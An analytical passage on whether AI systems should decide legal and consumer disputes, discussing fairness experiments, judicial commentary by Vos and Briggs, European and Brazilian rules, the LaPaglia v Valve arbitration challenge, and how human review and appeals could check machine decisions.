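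In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) compared fixed rules with discretion in an experiment played for money. The four players in each group each received 200 points, worth about four euro cents a point, and decided how many to pay into a shared project. Anyone who paid in less than the full amount faced a penalty and chose whether a computer or a fifth player would impose it. In one version, both had to follow the same table of penalties. In another, there were two tables, so a player who had contributed half would lose either 95 or 150 points. The computer picked a table at random, while the fifth player could choose.

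Players who had seriously broken the rule preferred the computer when the size of the penalty was uncertain. They generally rated human and computer penalties as equally fair, but when a human chose the milder table, they thought the penalty fairer than the same one from the computer. This is some evidence that people value leniency more when somebody has decided to be lenient. However, the computer chose the table by coin toss, so we can't infer from the experiment how people would regard software that had read their reasons and been lenient.

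In *Ruled by robots* (2024), over 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a human to redistribute money between people, yet they rated the humans' decisions more favourably. They tolerated results that differed from their own ideal if some principle could explain them, but reacted strongly against results that fitted no principle. By that standard, the guest might grudgingly accept £425 as an equal split of the income from reletting, while an unexplained refund of £317 would probably annoy both sides.

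### Ratings and behaviour

People who rate John Smith's case have no money at stake and don't have to wait for a decision. A real guest might have to choose between a free answer tonight and a hearing in eight months, and could reasonably pick the process she considers less fair. Participants in *Ruled by robots* chose one kind of decision-maker but rated the other more highly, so ratings are a poor guide to what people will choose.

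People's opinions about whether a machine judge is fair are also a poor guide to what they will do after losing. Chen and colleagues worry that people who see robot judges as unfair may be less inclined to obey the law, and they cite earlier research linking perceived fairness to compliance, but their own experiments measured only opinions. A platform that already holds the disputed money barely depends on the loser's compliance. Researchers would learn more by measuring how often losers appeal, pay voluntarily or use the service again, preferably after randomly assigning similar disputes to humans and machines.

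People's use of a dispute process is also weak evidence that they approve of it when they have few practical alternatives, as with an eBay buyer whose kettle is broken. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads the civil courts of England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, relied on such evidence in 2026 when he argued that people are content to let eBay settle their disputes, citing the old figure of 60 million a year.

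### A kettle or a home

Vos (2026), in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, says that most people accept rougher justice in a dispute about £50 than in one about millions, and will want machines to decide their minor disputes once they understand how much time and money this would save. Local Government Lawyer's *Routine judicial decision-making “will be informed or directed by machines”* reports his prediction that courts will at first use such systems only when the parties agree, but that agreement will "rapidly become automatic". Automatic agreement would protect a guest about as little as her agreement to the no-refund term did.

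Vos nevertheless thinks people should have a fundamental right to a final decision by another human, unless they have accepted some other method in advance. This exception could easily leave the right with little effect if a company's standard terms counted as acceptance. English law already prevents a company from using its terms to force a consumer's small claim into arbitration instead of court.

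In *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), Lord Briggs, a UK Supreme Court justice, predicts a "tsunami" of small and medium claims because a free chatbot can draft one in seconds. A judge takes far longer just to read it, so he thinks courts will have to use AI to cope. But he says the public and taxpayers should decide whether AI replaces judges, because he considers that a democratic question.

He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute about a second-hand kettle, but would want a human if they could lose their home, their liberty or access to their children. He expects the line between these cases to be hard to define and to move over time. He says that judges dispense "justice, equity and mercy", and suggests that humans are better than robots at the last two, at least.

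The John Smith experiments give Briggs's guess only weak support. The gap between human and machine was larger for a prison sentence than for a camera, as he would expect, but the difference was not statistically significant. His point about mercy also applies better to a sentencing judge than to one hearing the guest's claim. If the no-refund term were valid, an English judge would have no power to refund her, however merciful the judge felt.

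Vos and Briggs would disagree if the public voted to save money by abolishing appeals to human judges. Vos would see this as taking away something that ought to be a fundamental right, while Briggs would leave the choice to the public. Most voters seldom go to court, so they could approve a cheap system whose failures harm a small group of other people. That is a reason to make a human decision a right in some cases, even if Briggs is correct that the public should decide most of the matter.

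### Where the law requires a human

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK, guarantees a fair hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It doesn't mention humans, presumably because the drafters in 1950 saw no need to. Vos doubts that a machine can be such a tribunal, however reliable it is, but acknowledges that others disagree. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* adds that AI judging could damage people's sense of fair procedure even if it reduced bias. But Article 6 also guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time, which human judges with large backlogs sometimes fail to provide.

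People can give up some of these protections by freely agreeing to arbitration. In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that a speed skater had not freely agreed, because she couldn't compete professionally without accepting the arbitration clause. A guest who could have booked elsewhere would find it harder to argue that they hadn't freely agreed, unless every platform used the same clause.

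Vos (2026) draws a sharper contrast between courts and arbitration in *AI in Arbitration*. Replacing human judges in English courts would require legislation whatever Article 6 means, but parties to an arbitration can already choose a machine to decide their dispute. If the result went badly wrong, the loser might try to challenge the award as contrary to public policy. Vos thinks what happens then is a bigger question than whether to allow machine arbitration.

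The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems more than the decisions made with them. It classes AI as high-risk if a court uses it to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case, and it treats similar uses in alternative dispute resolution the same way. Ordinary administrative software, such as a tool for scheduling hearings, is not classed as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's preamble goes further, stating that final decisions must remain a human activity, but the preamble doesn't create duties by itself.

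These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, an EU arbitration provider can use an AI adjudicator without meeting them. The preamble also limits the category to dispute resolution that has legal effects for the parties. An arbitral award clearly has such effects, but a platform could argue that its refund tool doesn't.

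Data-protection law provides a more general safeguard. In the EU and the UK, someone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can usually ask for a human to intervene. Whether losing £900 is significant enough probably depends on the guest's circumstances.

Brazil has concentrated on how judges use AI. Its courts have a backlog of about 80 million cases, and its judges issue an average of nine decisions per working day, which leaves less than an hour for each. According to Briggs's summary of Resolution 615 of March 2025, judges must train before using AI and should prefer tools that the courts provide. A judge who uses a private subscription instead is personally responsible for the resulting decision and generally can't give the tool confidential documents. The court's internal system must record any use of AI, but judges don't have to mention it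 in their decisions, so an auditor can find out that a chatbot helped with a judgment when the losing party can't. This falls short of the complete transparency Briggs wants about how far AI assists or replaces judges.

### Awards that an AI may have written

The first American court case about how much of the job an arbitrator can leave to AI ended without an answer. In *LaPaglia v Valve*, LaPaglia, a consumer, lost an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the Steam game store. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award because of Arbitrator’s Alleged Use of AI*, the arbitrator issued a 29-page award on 7 January 2025, 15 days after the final written arguments and over the holidays. In April, LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to overturn the award, alleging that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

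LaPaglia said that the award contained facts that neither side had presented, including claims about the gaming platform Roblox, and that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) is sceptical, partly because he also relied on ChatGPT's opinion that an AI had probably written the award. Chatbots are unreliable at recognising machine writing. The outside facts are better evidence that something went wrong, although a careless human could have found them with a web search.

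The court dismissed the case on 9 December 2025 without deciding any of these issues. Bloomberg Government explains that the petition raised no question of federal law and that the sum in dispute was below the $75,000 needed to bring it in federal court on other grounds. Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) lists no later development. Most consumer awards are also below that threshold, so state courts may have to decide whether an arbitrator can delegate reasoning to AI.

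Even a petitioner who gets past that hurdle has a difficult task. California Courts' *Failure to Audio-Record Proceeding Doesn’t Invalidate Arbitrators’ Award* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court let an award stand even though the arbitrators had failed to make sure the hearing was recorded and had allegedly kept interrupting the claimant. In January 2026, California's Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the state Assembly. Law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law.

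### Does the reviewer correct anything?

Most of these rules rest on the assumption that human review improves a machine's work, and the public seems to share it. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 people assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm and kept the final say. The human's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others, according to a seminar notice of the same title from the Dutch law journal NJB.

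Adding a human reviewer closed the fairness gap among White and conservative participants and narrowed it among Black liberals, even when the review was minimal. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a smaller experiment, in which 264 people rated joint human–AI decisions about as fair as human ones.

The larger study warns of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. If people trust a two-minute review as much as a careful one, a platform has little commercial reason to pay for the careful one.

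It is less clear how much reviewers correct. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on criminal cases and found that AI aids had modest or no effect on judges' decisions about pretrial release and sentencing. Those judges evidently weren't just following the computer. But the typical aid in such cases is a risk score, which a judge can ignore without extra work. An AI adjudicator's draft is a full decision with reasons, so a reviewer who rejects it has to write another.

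In Michigan's fraud cases, investigators started with the computer's finding, and the agency later reversed 44% of the findings they had let stand. In experiments that Ujué Agudo and colleagues published in 2024, people judged simulated criminal cases with help from a system that was sometimes wrong. They were less accurate when they saw its wrong advice before forming their own view than when they saw it afterwards. A forum could therefore ask its reviewers to write down a provisional answer before opening the machine's draft.

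AI can help judges who decide cases themselves. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to one of three groups: the first received an AI assistant and training in how to use it, the second received the same assistant but only a general course on technology, and the third received only the general course. A district with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3%, and appeal rates fell slightly, though appeals are an imperfect measure of quality. The judges mostly used the assistant to look up law and help with drafting, and the training steered them towards tasks such as improving their own text. The trial is good evidence about this use of AI but has little bearing on judges who only approve a machine's decisions.

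Briggs doubts that litigants would really be getting a human judge if the judge only approved the AI's plan and reviewed its draft. He also asks whether judges who spend their careers reviewing would keep the skills they need to do it. An arbitration provider such as the American Arbitration Association, whose human arbitrators sign the AI's awards, could test its reviewers by giving them drafts with deliberate mistakes and withdrawing those drafts before anyone issued an award. If reviewers caught 35 out of 100, the provider would know that an arbitrator's signature was a much weaker safeguard than its customers supposed.

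Vos points out that reviewing everything a machine does uses up much of the time and money the machine was supposed to save. A forum could instead let the machine decide alone and involve a human only when someone objects.

### Could an appeal supply the fairness?

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) calls an appeal to a human judge an important safeguard, but notes that the right to challenge a judgment isn't absolute in every legal system. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests that a human might need the power to override a rule or algorithm because the data may contain errors, or the case may have unusual features that make the usual answer unreliable. An attractive design would combine the two ideas by having a strict AI adjudicator decide every case quickly and a human hear appeals from people who thought their case was exceptional.

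The design fails if the human hearing the appeal can only correct mistakes. If the AI correctly holds the guest to a valid 14-day term, a human who checks only for errors of fact or law will find nothing to correct, just as the human hearing an appeal from Arbitrus would have no power to order a refund. For the appeal to supply fairness, the appeal judge would need a wider mandate than the AI had, something like a New Zealand referee's power to consider how the company used its term, including the £850 it made from reletting the flat.

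Article 6 leaves some room for this arrangement. In *Albert and Le Compte v Belgium* (1983), a case about doctors' disciplinary bodies, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a first decision-maker need not meet the Article's requirements if a court with full power over the case can review the decision. A year later, in *De Cubber v Belgium*, it refused to apply that reasoning to an ordinary criminal court. So a later human hearing may be enough for a platform or a regulator's complaints scheme, but a state that replaced its trial judges with a machine could not safely rely on an appeal to make up for the lack of a human judge at trial.

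An appeal also helps only those who bring one. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 guests who lose under the strict rule deserve an exception, but only five of those 50 appeal. Even if the human decides every appeal correctly, the other 45 get nothing. Free appeals and a prominent appeal button would encourage more of them to appeal, and the AI could send some cases to a human without being asked. But the more exceptions the forum finds this way, the less the letting company can count on the deadline, so some of the original objections from defenders of strict enforcement would apply to the system as a whole.

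Vos observes that a machine can decide in seconds, while people take days or months to accept bad news. If the AI rejected the guest's claim on the evening she cancelled and gave her seven days to appeal, she could still be in hospital and miss that deadline too. The company would not yet have relet the flat either, so she would lack her best argument. A sensible forum would let her appeal until some weeks after the booked stay, when both sides would know what the cancellation had cost.
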